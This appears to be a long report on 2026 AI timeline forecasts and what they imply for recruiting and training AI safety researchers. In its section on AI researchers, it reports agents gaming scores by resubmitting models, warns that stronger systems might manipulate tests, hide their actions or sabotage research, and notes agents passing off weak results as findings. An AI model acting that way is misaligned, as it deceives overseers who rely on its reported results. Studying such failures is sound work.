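The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is AI good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. One reason they moved their dates was that the length of coding tasks AI could complete, measured by how long a person would need, seemed to be doubling about every four months, rather than the five and a half they had previously assumed. A reply under the post attributed much of the remaining gap between their forecasts to different intuitions about how quickly coding agents would improve.

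That spring the Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed a panel of experts, whose median date for AGI was 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100.

These dates are 20 years or more apart partly because they are for different things. The Institute's AGI must outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, while an automated coder only has to replace programmers. Someone could expect an automated coder in 2028 and AGI much later. Kokotajlo and Lifland don't expect such a long gap, because they think AI that writes all the code will speed up the research that produces better AI.

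The dates in the August forecast depend heavily on a few estimates. The simplest method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) starts from the factor by which AI speeds up programmers and assumes that the excess of this factor over 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that the factor was 2, that the excess doubles every five months, and that an automated coder will exist when the factor reaches 20. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings (log₂ 19), or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028. If the starting factor was only 1.04, which he treated as roughly the lowest plausible value, the same calculation gives the spring of 2030.

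The same update clarified that the forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. They do not predict what would happen if governments or companies decided to slow down.

The largest change came in November. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers who had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic reported on 5 November that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI itself. In August, even Kokotajlo's model had given less than a 4% chance of so much acceleration by November. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, at which point a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

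| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 |
| Lifland | April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | Spring 2026 | AGI | Median 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |
| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
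| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |

Outsiders could not properly check METR's result because Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the public version, calling it proprietary. Mother Jones also reports that most people in AI safety still thought extreme risks were more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

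The writer Ramez Naam had a different objection to the forecasts, that tests a computer can mark favour tidier problems than those in real research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used figures that OpenAI and Google had released about their own work, and found AI much less capable on real tasks than the forecasts implied. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than in *AI 2027*. The objection also applies to METR's estimate, which rests on scores from well-specified tests. But Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, the company METR studied, and progress may have differed between companies.

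In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz took a position between the two. He thought a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 was slightly less than 50% likely. He was also impatient with people who had needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. If he is right, forecasts changed in November partly because forecasters were catching up with old evidence, so the speed of that change is a poor guide to how fast AI was progressing.

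The same forecast can imply different deadlines for different jobs, and none of these events is exactly the deadline that matters to a recruit. A safety researcher may stop being useful when AI does the research better. A campaigner runs out of time when human decisions can no longer change the outcome, which Mowshowitz treats as a separate date.

### What a training lag costs

A simple model shows how the deadline and the lag interact. Suppose the deadline can arrive at any time with a constant yearly hazard *h*, so the chance that it has not arrived after *t* years is e^(−*ht*). A recruit becomes useful after a lag of *L* years and works until the deadline. Adding up the chance of still having time to work, from year *L* onwards, gives

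expected useful years = e^(−*hL*)/*h*

The table compares a two-year lag with a six-month lag. With the first hazard rate, the median deadline is about when the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AGI, and with the last it is a year away, close to the November forecasts.

| Hazard per year | Median time to deadline | Useful years, two-year lag | Useful years, six-month lag | Gain from the shorter lag |
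|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 23 years | 31.4 | 32.8 | 5% |
| 0.10 | 6.9 years | 8.2 | 9.5 | 16% |
| 0.35 | 2.0 years | 1.4 | 2.4 | 69% |
| 0.70 | 1.0 years | 0.35 | 1.0 | 186% |

Raising the hazard from 0.10 to 0.35 removes more than four-fifths of the value of a recruit with a two-year lag. Faster training becomes much more attractive relative to slower training, although the absolute gain from the shorter lag falls from 1.3 years to 1.0 because a nearer deadline cuts into the time saved. Short timelines are therefore a reason to move money from slow programmes to fast ones, but they don't make the fast ones more valuable.

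These figures leave out the cost of supervision, which is what makes a slow programme harmful and not merely less useful. Suppose a mentor gives a share *s* of their working time to each trainee until the training ends or the deadline arrives. A fraction *p* of trainees then stay and work as productively as the mentor. The work gained for each unit of the mentor's time is

(*p*/*s*) × 1/(e^(*hL*) − 1)

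Suppose each trainee takes a quarter of the mentor's time and a quarter of trainees stay in the field. If the hazard of the deadline arriving is 0.10 a year, a two-year programme returns 4.5 times the mentor time it uses. At a hazard of 0.35, the two-year programme only breaks even, but a six-month programme returns about five times the time it uses. Whenever the two shares are equal, the mentor breaks even if the programme lasts as long as the median time to the deadline. A researcher who expected a deadline in about two years could therefore reasonably turn away a promising student and accept an experienced engineer who needs less training.

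Claire Zabel, who leads Coefficient Giving's work on projects that would help if little time remains, has made a similar calculation with a fixed deadline. If only a year remains and changing careers takes three months, nine useful months are left, so waiting another month wastes more than 10% of them. *It's still up to us in 2027* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports this calculation in an appeal to listeners of the 80,000 Hours podcast.

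The size of that loss depends on the deadline. If the hazard is constant and the average wait is one year, a month's delay means a loss of 8%. At a hazard of 0.10 per year the loss is less than 1%, so someone with a good reason to finish a project first can reasonably do so.

A two-year programme is worth nothing if the deadline is fixed at one year, but it keeps some value under a constant hazard because the deadline may come late. At a hazard of 0.35, about a third of the programme's useful time falls after the fifth year. Slow training is partly a bet that the short forecasts are wrong, and whether it is a good bet depends on how much the extra people could achieve if AI arrived late.

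### Leverage on early and late AI

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a research note from January 2026, compares how much good a person could do, which it calls leverage, in three scenarios. In these, AI research and development becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The comparison sets aside how likely each scenario is.

People often argue that early AI offers more leverage because fewer others will have worked on the danger by then, and because the chance of AI taking over is higher. Cotton-Barratt had made the first of these points in 2015. Forethought accepts both but adds a factor that it thinks people had neglected. Preventing a takeover is worth more if the future that follows is a good one, so the value of the work is

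reduction in takeover risk × value of the future if no takeover happens

Forethought researchers Mia and Will estimated the second term by multiplying four probabilities. Each probability assumes that a takeover is avoided and that the earlier steps succeed.

| Probability | 2027 (Mia, Will) | 2035 (Mia, Will) | 2045 (Mia, Will) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No group of fewer than 20 people controls nearly everything | 76%, 80.1% | 80%, 86.5% | 75%, 80.1% |
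| No other catastrophe, such as war or an engineered pandemic | 97%, 98.5% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 95.5% |
| People with good enough values have power | 57%, 16% | 65%, 19.5% | 55%, 13.7% |
| They think well and bargain well with others | 50%, 34.5% | 55%, 41.6% | 40%, 40.1% |
| Product | 0.21, 0.044 | 0.27, 0.068 | 0.16, 0.042 |

(For 2045, Forethought prints 0.14 and 0.043. Mia's four figures multiply to 0.16, so her case for 2035 over 2045 is somewhat weaker than the note claims.)

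Both researchers rated 2035 highest. Very early AI would probably improve abruptly, which makes it easier for a few people to seize power. Late AI gives authoritarian countries, especially China, more time to take the lead. By Mia's figures, someone should concentrate on the 2027 scenario only if they could reduce takeover risk by at least 29% more there than in the 2035 one, and by Will's figures the threshold is 54%.

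Forethought found it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers could meet this condition, since they can start immediately and few others will be ready. It thought donors probably could not, because tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well in a year or two, with no time to start organisations or train staff. It therefore advised donors to aim at scenarios nearer 2035. It also judged outreach to school and university students much less valuable if AI comes in 2027.

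More time also lets a field grow. Forethought estimates that the EA community has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At that rate, it would grow to between 2.1 and 6 times its size over the eight years between the first two scenarios. But governments and other institutions would also have eight more years to notice the danger, so each additional person might contribute less. Forethought tentatively suggests that people trying to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups, should look even further ahead, towards 2045.

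The estimates are a weak basis for choosing between dates. Mia called her figures for three of the four probabilities "illegible guesses", and Will was especially unsure about the last one. They wrote that the same exercise on another day could easily have put 2027 first. Their agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they shared arguments. The idea that reducing risk is worth more in some futures than in others doesn't depend on the figures, and it is a good reply to anyone who thinks a short timeline alone settles what to work on.

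### Work that cannot wait

One way to handle uncertainty about when AI will arrive is to do the urgent work first. This is the right choice if AI comes early, and there will still be time for the rest if it comes late. The plan works well for a research project that can start in 2030 as easily as in 2026.

Growth, by contrast, compounds, because each year's recruits help to find and train the next year's. If a field would otherwise grow by 20% a year, pausing growth for two years leaves it, at every later date, 31% smaller than it would have been (1 − 1/1.2²), until it reaches a ceiling or finds a way to grow faster. Because of the mentor bottleneck, spending more at the end can't make up for those years, so Ord's point about serial depth applies to building a community as well as to research.

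Forethought likewise warned that postponing all long-term work has drawbacks. It also noted that short-term and long-term aims conflict less than they seem to, because a team that works on urgent problems now becomes a research community that can turn to others later. For example, a group that hires four experienced engineers to test current models will have four possible mentors in 2029 if advanced AI arrives late. The aims still conflict for work that achieves almost nothing in the short term, such as a university reading group for first-year students.

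*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a LessWrong essay that others were citing by April 2025, defends slow work on different grounds. It argues that research people have no hope of finishing in time can still be useful, because AI systems may be able to finish it. If people have already clarified a problem and made some progress, they can direct an AI system to continue that work. Otherwise they must rely more on the system's own judgement about what to study, when they may not know whether to trust it. The essay mentions decision theory and the theory of agents as subjects that would benefit.

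Commenters mostly disputed how much this is worth. One guessed that short timelines still make such research about ten times less useful, because it takes time away from testing current systems or working on policy. This commenter also feared that a mistaken theory could lead AI researchers in the wrong direction, and suspected that theorists liked the argument because it justified what they already did. Another questioned whether anyone could rely on a misaligned AI system to continue the work honestly.

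Two others disagreed about who would decide what AI researchers work on. The first said the heads of AI companies would decide, so a theorist they do not respect is wasting time. The second replied that the companies sell access to nearly their best models, and anyone could use those to continue their own research. That was true in 2025, but it is less likely to hold if companies keep their best systems for themselves, or if progress is so fast that a three-month-old model is far behind.

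A rough calculation suggests why the argument matters to theorists. At a hazard of 0.35 a year, a five-year project has a 17% chance of being finished before the deadline. If an unfinished project keeps a tenth of its value, the expected value rises from 17% to 26% of a finished project's value. This is still much lower than for a six-month project, which has an 84% chance of being finished in time.

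The essay makes a stronger case for existing researchers than for recruits, because someone with a half-developed theory has something to pass on when the deadline arrives, while a newcomer may still be reading. Even funders who expect an early deadline therefore have a reason to keep supporting the few people whom MATS called Connectors.

### Advice by career stage

Benjamin Todd had just published a book of career advice, *80,000 Hours*, when Qureshi (2026) interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast in May 2026. Todd described three scenarios individuals could plan for, from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and argued that not everyone needs to bet on the earliest.

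Todd's advice depends on career stage, so two people who agree about when AGI will arrive can be right to prepare for different dates. A senior government official can influence policy this year and may have retired by 2045, while a new graduate has little influence now but could have much more after ten years of promotions.

He also thought newcomers could enter the field faster than many people assume, and he expected his route to take months. It starts with 11 essential readings on AI and a BlueDot course. The newcomer then chooses between operations, technical research, and communications or policy, and asks people at suitable organisations what to do over the next three months to become the best candidate. While applying widely, they complete a project to show employers. 80,000 Hours published a separate guide to doing all this in three months.

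This works best when people bring most of the necessary skill from another job. Todd said that many organisations were short of managers, accountants and recruiters, and that communications and government work also needed people. An accountant already knows accounting but has to learn what an AI safety organisation does. In the model's terms, Todd was proposing to reduce *L* by recruiting people who had already done most of their training elsewhere.

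Todd gave METR as an example of an organization with more work than its staff could do. It had about 30 potentially valuable projects but could take on only one or two a quarter, so it would need about four to eight years to get through them. Todd used the example to encourage donations, but money helps only if METR can find people able to run the projects, and a graduate three months into the subject probably can't.

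By the end of November, 80,000 Hours had become much more insistent. Luisa Rodriguez told listeners that she used to answer "maybe" when people with worthwhile jobs asked whether they should move to AI safety. She now asked anyone who thought they could do the work to make a plan that week and apply for several jobs before Christmas. She believed the next year might be the last in which most people could make a difference.

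Rodriguez also reported Zabel's view that most people should influence AI companies from inside or outside, work on policy that can move very quickly, or do safety research that produces useful results soon. Training newcomers is not on this list. The appeal was itself a recruitment campaign, but it was aimed at people who already had skills and had thought about the risk for years.

She did not claim that the change would be easy. Organisations wanted people who understood the field and could direct their own work. Her colleagues who advise career changers found that people dropped out fairly often once they saw how much effort the change took. One colleague had entered the field by building a website that matched people with AI safety jobs, which led 80,000 Hours to hire him. His example fits Todd's advice to complete a visible project, but it is one success and does not show how many similar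 projects failed to lead to a job.

The route is probably realistic for some experienced people but too optimistic for the typical career changer. Both Clay and the experienced career changers mentioned earlier found it hard to enter the field. If a typical switch takes a year instead of three months, someone who believes in a one-year deadline would do better to donate or campaign from their current job, both of which Todd also recommended.

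### When a date changes the decision

Some of these disputes would end if everyone agreed on AI timelines. Naam and Lifland disagree mainly about how fast AI is improving, and better data from AI companies could narrow their disagreement. 80,000 Hours also changed its tone between May and November largely because its view of timelines had changed.

A better forecast of the date would not resolve Forethought's dispute with people who favour early scenarios, because they disagree about how much an extra person or dollar achieves in each scenario. The forecast still matters to the final decision, because the value of preparing for a scenario is its probability multiplied by that leverage.

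Suppose someone gives Forethought's 2027 scenario, in which AI arrives early, a 50% chance and its 2035 scenario a 10% chance. Using Mia's and Will's estimates, they should prepare for 2027 even if they could reduce takeover risk in that scenario by only 26% to 31% as much as in the 2035 one. Someone who gives 2027 a 5% chance and 2035 a 15% chance should prepare for 2027 only if they could reduce the risk about four to four and a half times as much as in 2035. Differences this large in people's probabilities affect the choice much more than the 29% and 54% in Forethought's note.

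Preparing for AI in 2027 isn't worthwhile for a student who is two years from any useful work, however likely that date is, unless they can find something useful to do sooner. They can believe that AI will probably arrive in 2027 and still be right to train for 2035, because that is the scenario in which their training would help. Mowshowitz similarly thought that plans in general should not depend on having more time than 2027 allows, or fail if the crucial events come later. A single student can't easily meet both conditions, but a field can, by employing some people who are useful now while training others.

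How it should divide its mentors between the two groups depends partly on how long new recruits take to become useful, and the programmes' results provide little evidence on this. MATS's employment figures for its alumni do not record how long each person took to do something useful, or how much of a senior researcher's time their training took up.

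## 2025 to 2026: whether automated research makes more people less valuable

A recruit who finishes training in time may still find that AI systems have taken over much of the work. An extra person might then add almost nothing to the field's total output, or might achieve several times as much by directing AI systems. Funders have to consider this too, because they could spend the money for a salary on AI labour instead.

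### Cotra's plan for a short window

Ajeya Cotra led Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grantmaking in 2024 and later joined METR. In an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded on 20 October 2025 and published in February 2026, she said that in the early 2030s AI would probably surpass the best human experts at every task they can do remotely from a computer. She thought that once AI could do almost all AI research, ten or more years of ordinary progress might take a year or two. By default, people might then have about 12 months before AI became too powerful to control.

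In those months, Cotra wants people to move as much AI labour as possible from improving AI to protecting society from it. The AI systems would work on alignment, repair security flaws in software, prepare defences against pandemics and help governments negotiate. She said OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had some version of this in their public safety plans.

The plan works only if the window lasts for months and people notice when it opens. AI must also become useful for protective work before it becomes uncontrollable. Cotra worried about systems that were very good at AI research but poor at everything else, because such systems would shorten the time left without helping anyone use it.

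She therefore wants people to start now on work that takes a long time no matter how clever the AI is. Her examples were stockpiling protective equipment and vaccines, and making the public familiar with the idea of a treaty between the US and China to slow AI down. AI systems might work out good terms quickly, but officials from both countries would still have to meet and agree to them. Ord's point about serial depth applies to AI systems too, since 100 of them can look for the next insight in a chain at the same time but can't skip any.

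Cotra thought the plan would most likely fail because companies would not carry it out. She guessed that a company with AI labour equal to 100,000 very able people might assign only the equivalent of 100 to safety, because its competitors would be close behind. Wiblin, who interviewed her, said that none of the companies had committed to a figure. A legal quota would be hard to enforce, since inspectors would need enough technical knowledge to decide what counted as safety research. She would much prefer the transition to take ten or 20 years rather than one.

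### Which research AI could take over

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *AI for AI safety*, had described the same hope as a contest between two feedback loops. In one, AI labour helps build more capable AI, which then supplies better labour. In the other, AI labour helps people make more capable AI safe to use, so they can safely get better help. If only capability research speeds up, slow and scarce human researchers have to keep pace with it. Carlsmith hoped to find a "sweet spot" in which AI could greatly improve safety but not overpower humanity. He admitted that it might not exist, or that companies might pass through it too fast to benefit.

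Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* set a more specific target, which he called an alignment MVP (minimum viable product). This is AI that can safely do all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He expected it to be easier to build than a safe superintelligence, and it could then do much of the remaining work faster than people. People might still be needed to check its work. They could check it as the AI produced it and step in only when they found a problem, so that checking did not hold up the research.

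Some kinds of research are easier for people to check than others. Some projects aim to improve a number, such as how often a model lies on a test. Empirical research has no single number to improve, but people can run further experiments to test a conclusion. Carlsmith worried most about conceptual research, such as work on the nature of agency or on overall strategy, where people can only think and argue about an answer. Experts already disagree about which alignment research by humans is good. Carlsmith proposed automating empirical research first, then using large amounts of it to find better ways of checking conceptual work.

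He saw other obstacles even with honest AI systems. Alignment is a young field, so developers have few examples of good work to train on and few experts to give feedback. If an AI system might be trying to sabotage the research, he would use it only for results that people can check very strictly, and only until they had found a way to make sabotage unlikely.

Some people reject this approach because they think human researchers must make radical progress on alignment before AI can help safely. Carlsmith quotes one group's objection that a plan to let AI do the work "never pays the cost of alignment". If these critics are right, AI cannot yet replace safety researchers, and an extra researcher is as valuable as ever. As of early 2024, MIRI's leaders went further and thought humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of intelligence, but should first look for ways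 to enhance human thinking. On that view, neither ordinary researchers nor computing power would solve the problem, and the most useful recruits would be campaigners who could win more time.

### Two ways AI labour could change a person's value

Two examples with invented figures show why these disagreements matter for recruitment. Both start with 600 technical researchers, roughly McAleese's count for 2025, who each produce one unit of research a year.

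Suppose first that AI labour equal to 6,000 researchers arrives, does the same kind of work and needs no help. Total output rises from the equivalent of 600 researchers to 6,600. One more person now adds 0.015% to the total (1/6,600), compared with 0.17% before (1/600).

Suppose instead that AI does 80% of the tasks that used to fill a researcher's day, and people must do the other 20%. If people spend all their time on those remaining tasks, each can complete up to five times as much research (1/0.2).

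| Case | Total output | Added by one more person | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI labour | 600 | 1 | 0.17% |
| AI adds the work of 6,000 researchers | 6,600 | 1 | 0.015% |
| AI does 80% of the tasks, people the rest | 3,000 | 5 | 0.17% |

The value of the extra person also depends on how much research output improves safety. If the field needs a fixed amount of research, the third column applies, and a new recruit is worth as much as before when AI adds 6,000 researchers and five times as much when people and AI share the tasks. If each tenfold increase in effort adds about the same chance of success, as Cotton-Barratt assumed in 2015, the last column applies, and the recruit is worth one-eleventh as much as before when AI adds 6,000 researchers and the same as before when people and AI share the tasks.

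A fivefold gain is the upper limit, reached only if checking the AI's work takes no time. If checking takes a quarter as long as doing the task, a person needs 40% of the old time for each piece of research (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25), and the gain is 2.5-fold. If checking takes as long as doing the task, there is no gain.

If checking AI's work takes no time, the gain in each researcher's productivity rises to 20-fold when AI does 95% of the tasks and 100-fold when it does 99%. Once AI can do every task, an extra researcher only adds to a very large supply of AI labour. Researchers could therefore become steadily more valuable for years and then lose most of that value quickly. A funder who sees researchers becoming more productive can't conclude that the field will need more of them later.

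Automated research could make people less valuable in some jobs sooner than in others. Cotra said that AI helped her friends in machine learning research far more than it helped her with grant decisions and strategy. Much technical safety research resembles ordinary machine learning, so AI may replace technical researchers before it replaces people who negotiate, advise governments or choose grants.

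### AI researchers on problems with a clear score

Anthropic's best evidence for automation comes from problems that a computer can score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built AI researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten known faults of language models to reduce. The faults included deception, agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs and revealing private information.

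For each fault, five AI researchers worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read a survey of earlier research, proposed ways to retrain a small model, trained it for about 30 minutes at a time and saw how every method scored. The rules barred them from copying a stronger model's answers and disqualified any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. Their best methods reduced all ten faults, including on a test the researchers had never seen. The improvements also held on models up to 4.7 times as large.

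For comparison, 28 human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, supplied 30 ideas for seven of the ten faults. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The people could not see results and improve their ideas. The AI figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably raised it. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on the model's other abilities, so the AI did not need a high score to beat them. Researchers at leading companies might also have done better with more time and stronger incentives.

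AI researchers still cost much less than people. An AI researcher cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while Chen and colleagues paid people $150 an hour. At those prices, five AI researchers working 6.4 hours each cost about $130, compared with $1,200 for one person working eight hours. The $130 excludes the processors used for training and the human work of choosing and validating the tests.

Chen and colleagues also compared 30 runs that started from human ideas with 30 in which the AI chose its own direction. The two groups performed about equally well, so experienced researchers may add little by suggesting where to start, at least on problems like these. But all 60 runs could draw on a survey of published research, most of it presumably by people. Without the survey, the AI closed 21% of the gap to a perfect score on one fault, instead of 29%. Chen and colleagues ran that test only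 once, so it is weak evidence that the survey mattered.

The AI researchers also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance. Monitors caught these cases, but Chen and colleagues warned that a system that pursued high scores more strongly might manipulate the tests or hide what it was doing. They also noted that AI researchers have no tests to work on for new or rare faults. They suggested that people choose or build the tests, AI search for promising methods, and people refine the best ones.

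### AI researchers on open questions

Open-ended research went much worse. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference. The agent, again running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for model use and further credit for processors to work on each question. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

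Both authors gave clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without human help and proposed research directions much like the authors' own. They then dismissed those ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and presented the weak negative results as real findings.

The agents also responded badly to criticism. AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human authors later raised and never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds, but the agents mostly added caveats and carried on. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. More money would not have helped, because the agents did not recognise that they needed to use it.

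Two papers are a very small sample. The authors also knew that AI had written the work and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own software and found nearly all the same problems. They planned further tests with newer models, including Claude Opus 5, so their result may not hold for long.

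Both studies used Claude Opus 4.8, so a difference in models can't explain why AI did so well in one and so badly in the other. The most likely explanation is the kind of task. In Chen and colleagues' study, the AI got a score after each attempt, while in Kirgis and colleagues' study it had to judge for itself whether it had answered the question. This fits Carlsmith's view that AI will take over research sooner where people can easily measure success.

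OpenAI's September claims fall somewhere between these results. *Research acceleration* (2026), which OpenAI published on 6 September, describes how AI was speeding up the company's own work and announces that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes OpenAI's definition of the intern as a system that carries out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have a more independent AI researcher by March 2028.

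According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that took between four and eight hours. That figure excludes failed tasks, so AI completed fewer than half of all such tasks alone. OpenAI made these measurements itself. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, the company's figures show how much work it gives to AI agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

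So far, AI seems closer to sharing tasks with researchers than to replacing them. This is consistent with METR's estimate from November that AI development at Anthropic was going about twice as fast as before. In the simple model of shared tasks, people become twice as productive when AI does half of the tasks and checking its work takes no time. But METR's estimate was for AI development in general, and safety research may benefit more or less than that.

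### Buying computing power instead of hiring

Even so, a funder may get more from some grants by paying for computing power. Cotra said over 80% of her organisation's grant money went to salaries. She thought most of it might have to go to AI model access or processor time within a few years. She wanted the organisation to record this spending separately and to keep testing whether AI could do its grantees' work. If AI proved especially good at mathematics, for example, the organisation could fund more mathematical safety research.

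At Chen and colleagues' price of $4 an hour, $100,000 pays for 25,000 hours of an AI researcher's work, or about 12 human working years of 2,000 hours each. The processors would cost extra. This is very good value for a problem with a reliable test, but poor value if the AI stops working on the important question in the first ten hours.

Some funders might save much of their money for the window after AI automates AI research, when AI labour could be far more useful. Cotra and Wiblin discussed holding billions of dollars for this. But a company with a large lead might keep its best models to itself, or charge outsiders a very high price for computing power that it wanted for its own research. Cotra guessed that outsiders would still be able to buy good AI labour at the start of the window, because the leading companies would be close rivals, but she was unsure about later.

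She suggested that funders own processors, or shares in companies such as the chipmaker Nvidia, so that their wealth would rise with the price of computing power. Funders who owned processors would also need permission to run the latest models on them. Many of the field's donors may already have some of this protection, because much of their wealth seems to depend on AI companies.

Spending the money well would also take people. At Open Philanthropy, a junior staff member usually proposed a grant, and two to four levels of management then had to approve it. Cotra doubted that this process could produce a sound decision to spend a billion dollars on AI labour. After FTX collapsed, she had made about 50 emergency grants in roughly six weeks but could not study any of them closely. A funder that wants to move much larger sums in a few months would need to decide beforehand which problems are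 worth the money and how to recognise a good result.

### People who can direct and check AI

The evidence from 2026 favours recruiting people with good judgement over people who can only carry out experiments. In the work that Kirgis and colleagues studied, AI could already do the engineering, but it failed to recognise when its evidence was too weak or when it should start again. In MATS's 2024 interviews, most small organisations wanted Iterators, who run experiments quickly. If AI keeps improving at this work, those organisations may need fewer Iterators and more people who can choose the right question.

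Checking papers could quickly become the limit on automated research. Kirgis and colleagues wrote that grading one paper in depth takes an expert days. Suppose grading takes two working days, and an AI agent working without a break writes a paper every six days. An expert can grade 2.5 papers a week and each agent writes about 1.2, so two agents nearly fill the expert's time. Adding a third agent would require another expert or a quicker way to reject bad work.

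The people best able to do this checking are mostly the experienced researchers who also train newcomers, so automation could make the shortage of mentors worse. Mentors who check an AI system's results have less time for trainees, and in the short run the AI's work may be more valuable. Trainees could also lose the simpler experiments they used to learn from, which would later leave the field with fewer people able to check research. A programme could respond by having its trainees check AI-written research under supervision, which would train them while getting the checking done.

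The need for experts to evaluate research may not last either. Carlsmith hoped that AI would help people do this, for example by dividing a difficult judgement into smaller ones. Better tests would also reduce the need. Someone who spends a year building a reliable test for a new kind of failure could let automated researchers try thousands of solutions, which is probably a better use of that year than trying a few by hand.

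### Why the field might keep growing anyway

Cotra's worry about the companies is also a reason to keep recruiting. If a company had AI labour equivalent to 100,000 people and used the equivalent of only 100 for safety, the 600 human researchers in the earlier example would still do 86% of the safety work (600/700). One more person would add 0.14% to the total, almost as much as with no AI. In the example with 6,000 AI researchers, the same company would be giving safety 6% of its AI labour, 60 times the share Cotra feared.

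On the same figures, anyone who persuaded this company to move another 1% of its AI labour to safety would add as much work as 1,000 researchers. Employees with a say in such decisions could therefore be especially valuable, as could campaigners and officials who can put pressure on the company from outside. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist was calling for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules in the same week that the company announced its research intern.

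Research that people finish before the window opens is useful even if companies move their AI labour. In two years, 600 researchers do 1,200 researcher-years of work. AI labour equal to 6,000 people would need about two and a half months to do the same amount. If the window lasts only 12 months, having that work already done saves a fifth of it. The saving is larger if the work includes early steps that AI could not have sped up.

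Automation may also fail. AI systems might sabotage the research, or people might never learn to tell good conceptual work from bad. The field would then need many more human researchers than it has, and it couldn't quickly make up for years without training them. If automation succeeds, a field that kept recruiting will have wasted some salaries, which is a much smaller loss.

The bigger drawback of continued growth is that it takes up the time of mentors, whom the field also needs to direct and check AI. This is a good reason to be selective about research trainees, but it hardly applies to recruits who learn most of their skills elsewhere. Cotra particularly wanted governments to adopt AI faster, because she feared that regulators would otherwise fall far behind the companies they regulated. A civil servant who knows how to get new software approved could start on that now without taking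 up a senior safety researcher's time.
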